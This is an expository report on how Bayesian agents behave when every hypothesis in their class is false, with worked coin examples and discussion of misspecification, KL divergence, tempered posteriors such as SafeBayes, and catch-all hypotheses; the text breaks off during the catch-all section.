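# How Bayesian agents can find out that all their hypotheses are false, and what they can do then

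## Bayesian agents, hypothesis classes and misspecification

A Bayesian agent is a human or artificial reasoner that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule when data arrive. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, describes the decision theory built on this idea as a mathematical model of reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. The theory's probabilities are subjective, meaning they measure how strongly the agent believes something.

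Before a Bayesian agent can learn anything, it needs a list of hypotheses about how the world might produce its data. It spreads its belief over the list, and Bayes' rule then shifts belief from the hypotheses that predicted the data badly to those that predicted it better. The rule never moves belief off the list, so if every hypothesis is false, the agent keeps shifting belief among false hypotheses and can become nearly certain of one of them. To notice this and respond sensibly, the agent needs tools that Bayes' rule does not supply. Statisticians have built many such tools, and philosophers of science and economists have argued over what they mean.

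### Bayes' rule and its normalising sum

In this report, a hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over the data the agent might see. For example, "The coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the tosses are independent" is a hypothesis because it fixes a probability for every possible sequence of tosses, while "The coin is biased" is not, because it leaves those probabilities open. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the agent spreads its belief over. Statisticians often call the whole class a model, but they also use that word for a single member.

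Suppose the class has $K$ members, $h_1$ to $h_K$. The agent starts with a prior $P(h_i)$ for each, its credence before the data, and the priors add up to one. Then it observes data $x$. The likelihood of $h_i$ is $P(x \mid h_i)$, the probability that $h_i$ gave to those data. Bayes' rule yields the posterior, the credence after the data:

$$P(h_i \mid x) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(x \mid h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(h_j)\,P(x \mid h_j)}$$

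The sum underneath is the marginal likelihood: the average likelihood over the class, weighted by the prior.

A drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. The agent picks a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Each coin has a prior of 1/2. The fair coin has likelihood 1/8 and the two-headed coin has likelihood 1, so the marginal likelihood is 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16. The posterior is 1/9 for the fair coin and 8/9 for the two-headed coin.

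These posteriors add up to one whatever the data are, because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. If both likelihoods had been a million times smaller, that factor would have cancelled, and the agent's credences would still be 1/9 and 8/9. They therefore don't show whether the hypotheses all predicted the data well or all predicted them badly. The marginal likelihood would have been a million times smaller, but that information is lost in the division. The one exception is when every hypothesis with a positive prior gives the data probability zero. The agent then has to divide by zero, and the rule gives no answer.

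It is easy to slip on this point. Kaplan (2021), in *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, writes that the denominator makes the posteriors total one as long as the true model is in the set. The arithmetic needs no such proviso, which is exactly why the total tells the agent nothing about whether the true model is there. The statistician George Barnard pressed the matter from the other side in an exchange with Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, which *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on the Error Statistics blog, reproduces. Barnard denied that anyone can ever enumerate all possible hypotheses. Once we allow for something we have not thought of, he said, "we lose the normalizing factor", because nobody knows what the missing terms in the sum would be. (Savage's reply was to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true.)

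Most hypothesis classes used in practice are infinite. A coin's bias, for example, can take any value between 0 and 1, so an integral replaces the sum. To compare several such models, an analyst first averages each one over its own prior. This turns each model into a single distribution over the data, which is a hypothesis, so the finite rule applies again. The averaging makes the result depend heavily on the prior. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) gives the example of a bell curve whose centre is unknown, with a prior for the centre that has standard deviation 10 and is practically flat over the region where the data lie. Widening that prior to 100 hardly changes what the agent believes about the centre after seeing the data, but it cuts the marginal likelihood, and so the model's odds against its rivals, roughly tenfold.

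### When the truth is outside the class

A hypothesis class is well-specified if it contains the distribution that produces the data, and misspecified if it does not. Even an infinite class can be misspecified. For example, the class of all independent coins, one for every bias from 0 to 1, is misspecified for a coin that lands tails, tails, heads, heads and repeats that pattern forever. In every member of the class, the tosses are independent given the bias, but in this sequence any two consecutive tosses determine the next one.

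The agent cannot learn that a hypothesis outside its class is true, because that hypothesis has prior zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) write that the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". They treat the Bayesian agent as a methodological fiction that has a prior over a well-defined set of hypotheses and a likelihood for each, and that learns only by conditioning on data. They compare the scientist who uses this agent to a principal in economics who employs an agent with different aims. The scientist does not share the agent's certainty that some member of its class is the exact and complete truth. Gelman and Shalizi report that they have never seen a social science model that came close to being the whole truth, and that however many specifications they consider,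 there are always others they had not thought of.

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their textbook *Bayesian Theory*, sorted the possible situations into three cases, and their labels have stuck. (The M stands for the set of models under comparison.)

- M-closed: the truth is in the class, although the agent does not know which member it is.
- M-complete: someone can describe the truth, but it is not in the class, perhaps because nobody could compute with it.
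- M-open: nobody can write the truth down.

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (Zulj, Jin and Magnusson, 2024) illustrates the middle case with an outcome that depends on infinitely many influences. A mathematician can write down the infinite sum and prove theorems about it, but no analyst could include it among the candidate models. For the M-open case, Yao lists ordinary reasons why the analyst can't specify the truth: it is too hard to conceive or compute, or the analyst lacks the time or expertise.

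These are the most common definitions, but Zulj and colleagues note that the field has not fully agreed on the last two. Part of the confusion is over whether the cases describe the world or a person's state of mind. In *Model selection as point estimation* (2022), Gutiérrez-Peña summarizes Bernardo and Smith's cases as states of mind. M-closed "corresponds to believing" that one of the models is true. In the middle case, there called M-completed, the person has a separate belief model and uses it to judge the candidates. In the M-open case, the person has no such model. Kaplan complains that the literature, including Bernardo and Smith, conflates the belief model with the true model. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) explicitly adopts the subjective reading. There, the "data generating process" is what the decision maker would believe after unlimited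 reflection, and any model she can actually use only approximates it.

*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* takes the M-open case much further.

That 2023 paper assumes no generating distribution, so it makes no sense to speak of a true model. Its example is the complete works of Shakespeare read as a sequence of letters, because even the most sophisticated analysis would not enable anyone to generate a 155th sonnet. Because these definitions are so loose, two people may reasonably disagree about whether a data set is M-open or M-complete, as *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) concedes.

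To find out whether its hypotheses have failed, an agent needs to distinguish the M-closed case from the other two, in which the class is misspecified. The difference between M-complete and M-open matters later, when the agent tries to repair the class. In the M-complete case, someone can describe the missing hypothesis, so the agent may be able to add it, or at least measure its candidates against it. In the M-open case, nobody can describe it, so the agent has nothing definite to add.

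An agent that runs Bayes' rule behaves as though its situation were M-closed, even when it is not. It is then unclear what its credences mean. According to Gutiérrez-Peña's summary, assigning probabilities to the models "does not make sense" outside the M-closed case. Gelman and Shalizi note that most statisticians do not believe their models, so that their honest prior for the whole class is 0, although it must be 1 in the formula. One can instead read the credences as conditional, so that a credence of 0.9 in a hypothesis means 0.9 assuming that some member of the class is true. The calculations stay the same, but a credence of 0.9 no longer justifies a bet at nine to one on the hypothesis itself.

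### Which is best, and is any good enough?

The posterior shows which candidate hypothesis does best, but not whether any candidate is adequate. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high is better than one that reads 10 degrees too high, but neither is any use for deciding whether a child has a fever.

A hypothesis or class is adequate if it fits the data well enough for its purpose, judged without comparing it with other members of the class. It can be adequate without being true. Gelman and Shalizi point out that with enough data an analyst could reject any model now used in social science, so requiring truth would rule out all of these models. They ask instead whether a model resembles the source of the data closely enough, in the respects that matter, for reasoning from it to be reliable. Procedures that test this are called model criticism.

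Some Bayesians argue that data can count against a hypothesis only by comparison with a rival. A fair coin gives every sequence of 100 tosses the same probability, $2^{-100}$, so a run of 100 heads is no less probable on that hypothesis than any jumbled sequence. The run counts against the fair coin because a two-headed coin would be certain to produce it, which gives a likelihood ratio of $2^{100}$ to 1 in favor of the two-headed coin. Arbital's *Strictly confused*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, accepts that this is a relative failure but holds that a hypothesis can also fail absolutely, without comparison to a rival. This happens when it predicts the data much worse than would be expected if it were true.

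Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says roughly that the evidence from an experiment lies entirely in the likelihoods of the data actually observed. Fletcher (2013), in *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle*, argues that the principle assumes a statistical model that fits the data sufficiently well. If so, there is a reason to check the fit first, and nobody can cite the principle to show that the check is unnecessary. Working scientists seem to treat the check as standard. KIPAC, an astrophysics institute, teaches students in its course notes that no inference problem is really complete until they have assessed whether the data are consistent with their assumptions.

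### Surprise, Kullback-Leibler divergence and p-values

The surprise of data under a hypothesis is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis assigned to them, $-\log P(x \mid h)$, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 0.69 nats of surprise, and one with probability 1/100 carries 4.6. Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise* describes data with probability 1 as completely unsurprising and data with probability 0 as maximally surprising. Surprises add up over independent coin tosses, so any sequence of 100 tosses carries 69.3 nats under the fair-coin hypothesis. A large surprise is therefore a bad sign only if it is large compared with what the hypothesis led one to expect.

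Surprise also shows in another way what the normalising sum hides. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule says that

$$\log\frac{P(h_1 \mid x)}{P(h_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} + \text{surprise}(h_2) - \text{surprise}(h_1)$$

Only the difference between the surprises enters. Add 50 nats to both and the agent's beliefs stay where they were.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis $p$ is from the distribution $q$ that produces the data. It is the average extra surprise from predicting with $p$ when the data come from $q$:

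$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If a coin is fair and the hypothesis says 75% heads, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14 nats per toss. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time and the hypothesis says it is fair, the divergence is 0.13 nats per toss. Yao notes that when the truth is outside the class, model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the model with the smallest divergence from the truth, even if that divergence is large.

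A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one in some chosen feature of the data, such as the number of tails. For example, if six tosses come out HHHHHT, the p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair is the probability of one tail or none, which is 7/64, or about 0.11. The p-value can also depend on the experimenter's plan, as an example on Arbital shows. If the plan was to toss until the first tail, the natural feature is the number of tosses, and a fair coin needs six or more with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. The tosses and their likelihood, 1/64, are the same under both plans, but only the second p-value is below the customary threshold of 0.05. Many Bayesians distrust p-values because they depend in this way on results that never happened.

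A very low p-value means that something has happened that would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true, though a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A high p-value is much less informative. As Gelman and Shalizi put it, this aspect of the data would be unsurprising if the model were true, and how strongly that supports the model depends on how easily a false model would also have passed the test.

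### An agent with two coins in mind

Suppose an agent decides in advance to watch 100 tosses of a coin. It considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and that it lands heads with probability 0.9, and gives each a prior of 1/2. Under both hypotheses, the tosses are independent. The agent sees 50 heads and 50 tails, in no obvious pattern.

The likelihood of the exact sequence is $0.8^{50} \times 0.2^{50}$ under the first hypothesis and $0.9^{50} \times 0.1^{50}$ under the second. If the agent records only the number of heads, both likelihoods are multiplied by the number of ways to arrange 50 heads among 100 tosses, and this factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

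Anyone watching the agent would immediately think of a fair coin. For the onlooker the case is M-complete, because this hypothesis is easy to describe but is not in the agent's class. The class contains only 0.8 and 0.9, so the agent gives a fair coin no prior probability.

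## What updating does when every hypothesis is false

The two-coin agent has seen its 50 heads and 50 tails, and it now applies Bayes' rule. Both priors are 1/2, so the posterior odds equal the ratio of the likelihoods:

$$\frac{0.8^{50}\times 0.2^{50}}{0.9^{50}\times 0.1^{50}}=\left(\frac{0.16}{0.09}\right)^{50}\approx 3\times 10^{12}$$

The agent ends up nearly certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Its credence in the 0.9 hypothesis has dropped to about 3 in 10 trillion.

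The winning hypothesis, 0.8, fits the data very badly. A coin with an 80% chance of heads should give about 80 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 4, and it gives 50 or fewer only about twice in 100 billion sets of 100 tosses. The surprise of the sequence was 91.6 nats under the 0.8 hypothesis, where about 50 would have been normal, but it was 120.4 nats under the 0.9 hypothesis, and only the difference of 28.8 nats affects the odds. More data of the same kind increase the agent's confidence in 0.8. After 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, the agent still gives the next toss an 80% chance of heads, and its odds on 0.8 have grown to about $10^{125}$ to one.

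With worse hypotheses, the agent would have become even more confident. If the two hypotheses had been 0.99 and 0.999, the same 100 tosses would have favored 0.99 by about $6\times 10^{49}$ to one, although 0.99 describes a fair coin much worse than 0.8 does.

### Where the posterior ends up

The coin example follows a general rule. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution $q$, and nothing the agent does affects them. Each observation $x$ adds $\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}$ to the log odds of hypothesis $p_1$ over hypothesis $p_2$. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches its expected value under $q$, which is a difference of two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

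$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}=KL(q\,\|\,p_2)-KL(q\,\|\,p_1)$$

If the coin is fair, its divergence from the 0.8 hypothesis is 0.223 nats per toss, and its divergence from the 0.9 hypothesis is 0.511. The difference is 0.288 nats per toss, or 28.8 nats over 100 tosses, which is the figure above.

Write $d(h)$ for the divergence of the truth from hypothesis $h$, and $d^*$ for the smallest divergence in the class. After $n$ observations the posterior is roughly

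$$P(h\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\approx P(h)\,e^{-n\,(d(h)-d^*)}$$

so every hypothesis with more than the smallest divergence loses credence exponentially fast. The statistician Robert Berk worked out this behavior in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for classes too rich for any finite list of parameters to describe, and also worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

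Real observations often depend on one another, and Cosma Shalizi took up that case in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). The relevant quantity is then the divergence per observation in the long run:

$$d(h)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid h)}\right]$$

(Gelman and Shalizi print this ratio upside down. Taken literally, their formula would make every divergence zero or negative and hand the victory to the worst hypothesis.)

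Two hypotheses can also be equally far from the truth, as 0.2 and 0.8 are when the coin is fair. If the agent has only these two, each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead. A lead of ten is common after 100 tosses (55 heads to 45 tails), and it puts the odds on 0.8 at about a million to one. But the lead keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the agent will eventually be just as sure of 0.2, and later of 0.8 again. Berk showed that this can go on forever when several hypotheses share the smallest divergence.

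How much of this one can rely on depends on the size of the class. For infinite classes, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show through examples that it isn't enough for the prior to give some probability to every neighborhood of the nearest hypothesis. Finite classes are much simpler, and Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, uses a short argument about them. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to each observation just before seeing it. It is also an average of the likelihoods, so for every hypothesis $h$ in the class

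$$P(h)\,P(x\mid h)\;\le\;\text{marginal likelihood}\;\le\;\max_j P(x\mid h_j)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total surprise exceeds that of the best hypothesis, $h$, by at most $-\log P(h)$. For the two-coin agent, this bound is 0.69 nats over its whole life. The bound holds for every possible sequence of data. But the right-hand inequality means that the agent's total surprise can never be lower than that of the best hypothesis, so the agent forecasts badly if the best hypothesis in the class does.

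### Why the agent does not see it coming

The agent's own beliefs imply that none of this will happen to it. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian agent gives probability one to its posterior concentrating on the truth. As Gelman and Shalizi summarize the conditions, the prior must not rule the truth out, and the data must be rich enough for some method to find it. An agent whose hypotheses are all false still thinks the theorem covers its case, and it gives probability zero to all the data on which its posterior would fail to concentrate on the truth.

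Before the first toss, the two-coin agent is certain that the long-run share of heads will be either 0.8 or 0.9, so it gives a share of 0.5 probability zero. Yet no finite run of tosses can rule out either hypothesis, because both give every finite sequence some positive probability. However many tosses the agent has seen, its beliefs imply that the shortage of heads so far was due to chance and that the coin will land heads 80% or 90% of the time from now on.

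The statistician Philip Dawid proved a companion theorem about forecasts in 1982. Suppose an agent announces a probability of rain every day and learns each day's weather before its next forecast. Suppose also that some rule picks out a long series of days using only what the agent knew before each outcome, such as all the days on which it announced about 80%. The agent is certain in advance that, in the long run, the share of rainy days in the series will match its average forecast for those days, meaning that it will be well calibrated. The two-coin agent settles on forecasting heads with 80% probability while heads come up half the time, even though it had given such a permanent gap probability zero.

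Both theorems are correct, but they are about the probabilities that the agent assigns to its own future. Those probabilities come from the same hypothesis class that is in question, so an outsider who doubts the class learns nothing from the agent's confidence in it.

### The principal-agent argument

Gelman and Shalizi build their comparison between scientists and employers on these results. An employer cannot supervise an agent without cost or error, and the scientist has a similar difficulty. Set out step by step, the argument goes like this:

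1. The Bayesian agent learns only by conditioning on data, so its beliefs never leave the class it started with.
2. The scientist who uses the agent has good reason to think that the truth is outside that class.
3. In that case the posterior heads for the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. These may or may not give correct values for the quantities that the scientist cares about.
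4. The agent cannot warn the scientist, because it gives probability zero to its own failure.
5. So the scientist has to look for trouble by some means other than the agent's posterior.

The coin that repeats tails, tails, heads, heads illustrates step 3. An agent whose class contains every coin with independent tosses will settle on the fair one. That answer is exactly right if the scientist wants to know how often the coin lands heads, so the false assumption of independence does no harm there, but it is useless for predicting the next toss. An agent who believes the coin is fair has 0.69 nats of surprise on every toss, while anyone who spotted the pattern would have none. Gelman and Shalizi point to econometric examples where the damage also ranges from none to severe, although those use maximum likelihood, which has no prior.

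Step 2 is the natural step to dispute. A Bayesian can reply that the scientist should have used a larger class of hypotheses, one that includes patterns as well as biases. A larger class helps if it contains the truth or something near it, but it can also make things worse, as the regression experiments below show.

The comparison with employment is loose in one respect. A dishonest steward hides the accounts, whereas the Bayesian agent hides nothing. The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.9 were there to read all along, and both were tiny compared with what either hypothesis led one to expect. What the agent lacks is a rule that does anything with that fact. Nor does the argument require two people. One reasoner can do both jobs if it keeps a record of how well its hypotheses predicted and has some procedure besides conditioning for judging that record. (Gelman and Shalizi's own procedure is to compare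 the real data with data simulated from the fitted model.)

### The nearest hypothesis and the most useful one

Even an agent that has found the nearest hypothesis may act badly on it. Suppose a machine breaks down on 2% of days, but its owner considers only two hypotheses, a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 8%. The divergence from the true rate is 0.041 nats per day for 0.1% and 0.034 for 8%, so the posterior moves toward 8%, and after 1,000 typical days the odds are about a thousand to one in its favor. The owner is then offered insurance that costs 5 a day and pays 100 for each breakdown. At the true rate the insurance is worth 2 a day, so the owner should refuse it. An owner who believes the rate is 8% values it at 8 a day, buys it, and loses 3 a day on average. An owner who believed the rate was 0.1% would have correctly refused it.

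Divergence is calculated from the logarithms of probabilities, so a hypothesis that gives events a very low probability is penalized heavily each time one happens. That is why 0.1% loses to 8%, although 0.1% is much closer to 2% on an ordinary scale. Which kind of closeness the owner should care about depends on the decision, which is not an input to Bayes' rule.

Updating can also fail when the nearest hypothesis would serve well, because the posterior may not concentrate on it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example using linear regression, the standard method of predicting an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The models had 0 to 50 inputs, or 0 to 100 in a second round, and all assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

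That was the only false assumption. To produce each data point, Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a fair coin toss. On tails, they drew the inputs from a standard bell curve and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set all the inputs and the outcome to zero, with no noise. In a control experiment, they left out the coin and used the formula for every point, with noise variance 1/40 to keep the average noise variance the same.

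The best member of the class is also the same in both experiments. It has four inputs, each with weight 0.1, and noise variance 1/40. Of all the members, it has the smallest divergence from the truth and the smallest average squared error, and its noise variance equals that average.

Grünwald and van Ommen measured the squared errors of the agent's predictions, and checked whether its most probable model had four inputs and whether its errors were as small as it expected. Ordinary Bayesian updating did very well on all three measures in the control experiment. It did very badly on all three when the noiseless points were mixed in, because it put most of its credence on models with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered with very large samples, but it needed much more data with 100 available inputs than with 50. In the control experiment, the extra inputs made almost no difference. Grünwald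 and van Ommen suspect, but do not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs.

Making the hypothesis class bigger does not always fix misspecification. The agent with 100 inputs had all the hypotheses of the agent with 50, plus others, but it did worse because none of the added hypotheses was true.

Updating goes wrong here because the average of many bad models can look better than the one good model. At the noiseless points every input is zero, so the models all predict nearly the same outcome and their average has little uncertainty. Everywhere else they disagree, so the average has a lot of uncertainty. This resembles the true pattern of noise, which no single model can reproduce. Measured by surprise, the average does predict better than the best model, and Grünwald and van Ommen accept that someone who only cares about surprise has no reason to give up ordinary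 updating. The problem is for someone who wants accurate predictions of the outcome itself. They also admit that they chose the example to be nasty, and leave open how often real data behave this way.

### Slower updating

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. It raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h_i\mid x)=\frac{P(h_i)\,P(x\mid h_i)^{\eta}}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(x\mid h_j)^{\eta}}$$

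With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. With $\eta=0.5$, 100 tosses count as much as 50 would under Bayes' rule. Statisticians often call the result a tempered posterior.

Choosing $\eta$ is difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen found that putting a prior on it and updating by Bayes' rule tends to select values near 1, which does not help. Their method, SafeBayes, tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and, before each observation, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then calculates the surprise of the new observation under each hypothesis and averages these surprises, weighted by the tempered posterior. SafeBayes picks the $\eta$ with the smallest sum of these averages over all observations.

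The ordinary Bayesian score averages the models' predictions and then takes the surprise of that average, which is why a mixture of bad models could score well. If the agent instead takes the surprise of each model separately and then averages, a learning rate that spreads credence over many bad models scores poorly.

SafeBayes worked very well in the regression experiments. It needed about twice as much data as in the control experiment, which is what one would expect even from a good method, because half the points were noiseless and nearly uninformative. When the class was well-specified, it did only slightly worse than ordinary updating. In a smaller demonstration with polynomial curves and 100 data points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4. Standard methods for choosing among models, including cross-validation, also had serious trouble with these data.

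Overconfidence is a milder problem than choosing the wrong hypothesis, but probably a more common one. Suppose someone averages 100 measurements of a length and assumes that each has an error variance of 1, when the real variance is 100. Her posterior for the length has a standard deviation of about 0.1, however widely the measurements scatter, because the formula uses her assumed variance. The real standard error is 1. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, suggest drawing new data sets of the same size from the original data, with replacement, computing a posterior from each, and averaging the posteriors. The averaged posterior reflects the scatter in the data, so her standard deviation rises to about 1. If her assumed variance was correct, the method makes the posterior variance about twice as large as it should be, which is a modest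 drawback given the protection it provides.

Massari studies another way of learning slowly. After each observation, his agent works out what Bayes' rule recommends but moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way there:

$$\text{new credence}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{old credence}+\alpha\times\text{Bayesian credence}$$

Psychologists and economists have often found that people under-react to evidence in this way, and have usually treated it as a bias. In Massari's example, a coin is fair and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.7. A Bayesian converges on 0.4, which is nearer to the true value of 0.5. An agent that kept a third of its credence on 0.7 would forecast heads with probability exactly 0.5. The slow agent never settles on either hypothesis if $\alpha$ is below 2/3. With $\alpha=0.2$, its forecasts are between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time, and there they are better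 than the Bayesian's.

Massari then puts the two agents, with the same information and patience, into a model of a financial market. If some mixture of the hypotheses is more accurate than any single one and $\alpha$ is small enough, the Bayesian eventually loses all its wealth to the slow learner. The slow learner never loses all its wealth to the Bayesian, whatever the data. With two equally probable hypotheses and $\alpha=0.2$, the probability that the slow learner assigns to the whole data sequence is always at least 1/32 of the Bayesian's, so its log loss exceeds the Bayesian's by at most 3.5 nats. How small $\alpha$ has to be depends on the truth, which the agent doesn't know, and choosing a tiny value to be safe raises this limit, to 69 nats at $\alpha=0.01$.

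Massari gives two replies to the objection that the Bayesian should have included everything between 0.4 and 0.7 from the start. The Bayesian would then learn more slowly if one of the original two hypotheses were true. It would also see no point in adding hypotheses, because it is already certain that one of those two is true.

Slower learning doesn't help the two-coin agent. A learning rate of 0.4 leaves it with odds of 100,000 to one on 0.8, and more tosses will raise them again. SafeBayes would not even slow the agent's learning, because faster learning only gets it to the better of its two hypotheses sooner. Massari's rule can't help either, since no mixture of 0.8 and 0.9 is below 0.8. These methods work when the hypotheses contain something useful that ordinary updating misses or throws away, and this agent's hypotheses don't.

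### What a credence in a false hypothesis can mean

A scientist who gives positive probabilities to hypotheses she knows are false can't be reporting how likely they are to be true. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Vassend 2022) and *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (Sprenger 2019) discuss what else the probabilities could mean. Any interpretation of them should avoid implying that 0.8 is a good description of a fair coin.

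On one interpretation, which Sprenger attributes to Vassend, an agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability that it is closer to the truth than any other in the class. This works well for the two-coin agent, because after 50 heads in 100 tosses anyone should be nearly certain that 0.8 is closer to the truth than 0.9.

But people have to agree on what "closer" means. In the insurance example, 8% is closer by divergence and 0.1% is closer by subtraction, and the posterior favors the one that is closer by divergence. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* argues that practical concerns pervasively influence whether a Bayesian probability assignment is rational, and they could enter here through the choice of measure.

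An agent's credences can be badly off even when everyone agrees on how to measure closeness. Take the agent with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 that saw 55 heads in 100 tosses. The 0.8 hypothesis is the closer one exactly when the coin's real bias is above 1/2. Someone who began by treating all biases as equally likely would now give that a probability of about 84%, or odds of roughly five to one. The agent's odds are about a million to one, which is far too confident if its credence in a hypothesis is supposed to be the probability that the hypothesis is closest.

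The hypothesis closest to the truth can still be arbitrarily far from it. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, argues that Bayesianism can accommodate the idea that some hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, but can hardly accommodate the idea that a hypothesis is approximately true in an absolute sense. That seems right, so this interpretation doesn't help when every hypothesis in the set is far from the truth. The agent that considered only 0.99 and 0.999 was correct that 0.99 was closer, but anyone who bet on 0.99 would have been ruined.

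Sprenger defends the conditional reading, in which every credence is conditional on the supposition that some hypothesis in the class is true. He argues that likelihoods already work this way. The probability of two sixes in two rolls of a fair die is 1/36 even if no perfectly fair die exists, because the statement only describes what would happen if one did. He treats priors and posteriors the same way.

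On this view, there is nothing wrong with the two-coin agent's arithmetic. If the coin had to be one or the other, 0.8 would be the overwhelming favorite. But the supposition is false, and Sprenger acknowledges that how far to trust a model's predictions depends on how adequate the model is. An engineer who computes the path of a cannonball without air resistance, for example, has to correct the result from experience. So Sprenger doesn't claim that a high credence makes a hypothesis reliable. But he leaves open how to draw conclusions about the real world from conclusions about the supposed one, which is the hard part for an agent that has to act.

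Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a tool for stabilizing estimates. Statisticians often penalize extreme parameter values when they fit a model, to avoid fitting noise in the data, and a prior can do the same job. For example, suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. The raw frequency of heads is 1, but a prior equivalent to ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails gives an estimated probability of heads of 13/23, or about 0.57. The analyst doesn't have to believe that the prior describes real tosses. The prior is good if the estimates are good, and the analyst can test it along with the rest of the model.

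On this account, it is not a problem that updating favors the best of a bad set, because nobody offered the credence as a reason to trust the hypothesis. Trust has to come from the tests. The account fits a prior on a coin's bias very well, but it is much less clear what the two-coin agent's odds of three trillion to one could be stabilizing. Gelman and Shalizi do not seem to have much use for such numbers. They report that in their own study of American voting patterns, they never computed the probability that any particular model was true.

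## Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis

A Bayesian who does want to use such credences can add one more hypothesis, "none of the above", and give it a little of the prior. If the stated hypotheses all predict badly, Bayes' rule should move credence to "none of the above", and the agent will have rejected all its stated hypotheses without any outside tool. This is the catch-all hypothesis that Savage suggested to Barnard.

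The argument for including a catch-all hypothesis is based on Cromwell's rule, under which only logical truths get a prior of one and only logical falsehoods get a prior of zero. (Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.) The two-coin agent breaks the rule because it is certain that the coin's bias is 0.8 or 0.9, although a fair coin is logically possible. Giving a catch-all a positive prior is one way to obey the rule, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) point out in *New Theory about Old Evidence*.

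### A reserve for future theories

The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to represent an open mind. He gave numerical priors to the stated hypotheses but not to the catch-all, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him. Scientists usually choose a prior for a theory by comparing it with its rivals, but the catch-all has no content to compare except that the other hypotheses are false.

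In 1992, John Earman described the catch-all as a well from which new theories draw their initial probability. Suppose the two-coin agent assigns 0.01 to the catch-all. When someone thinks of the hypothesis that the coin is fair, the agent might move 0.004 to it, keep 0.006 in the catch-all, and leave its credences in the 0.8 and 0.9 hypotheses unchanged.

Earman objected to this because later theories have to start with smaller and smaller priors, and because a scientific revolution also takes credence from the old theories. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) discusses his example of Einstein's special relativity, which took credence from the theories of Lorentz and Abraham. The shrinking priors matter less when data are plentiful. If a total prior of 0.01 is set aside for new theories and each takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 0.00001. But a true fair-coin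 hypothesis gains 0.223 nats per toss on the 0.8 hypothesis, so it makes up that handicap in about 50 tosses.

The rules for splitting a new hypothesis off the catch-all have problems too, but a more basic difficulty arises before anyone has thought of the fair-coin hypothesis.

### The missing likelihood

Like "The coin is biased", "none of the above" doesn't give a definite probability to any sequence of tosses, so strictly speaking it isn't a hypothesis and has no definite likelihood. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of "the utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall", where the catchall is "none of the above".

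Write $\tau$ for the catch-all's prior, $L$ for the probability it gives to the data, and $M$ for the marginal likelihood of the stated hypotheses. Then

$$P(\text{catch-all}\mid x)=\frac{\tau L}{\tau L+(1-\tau)M}$$

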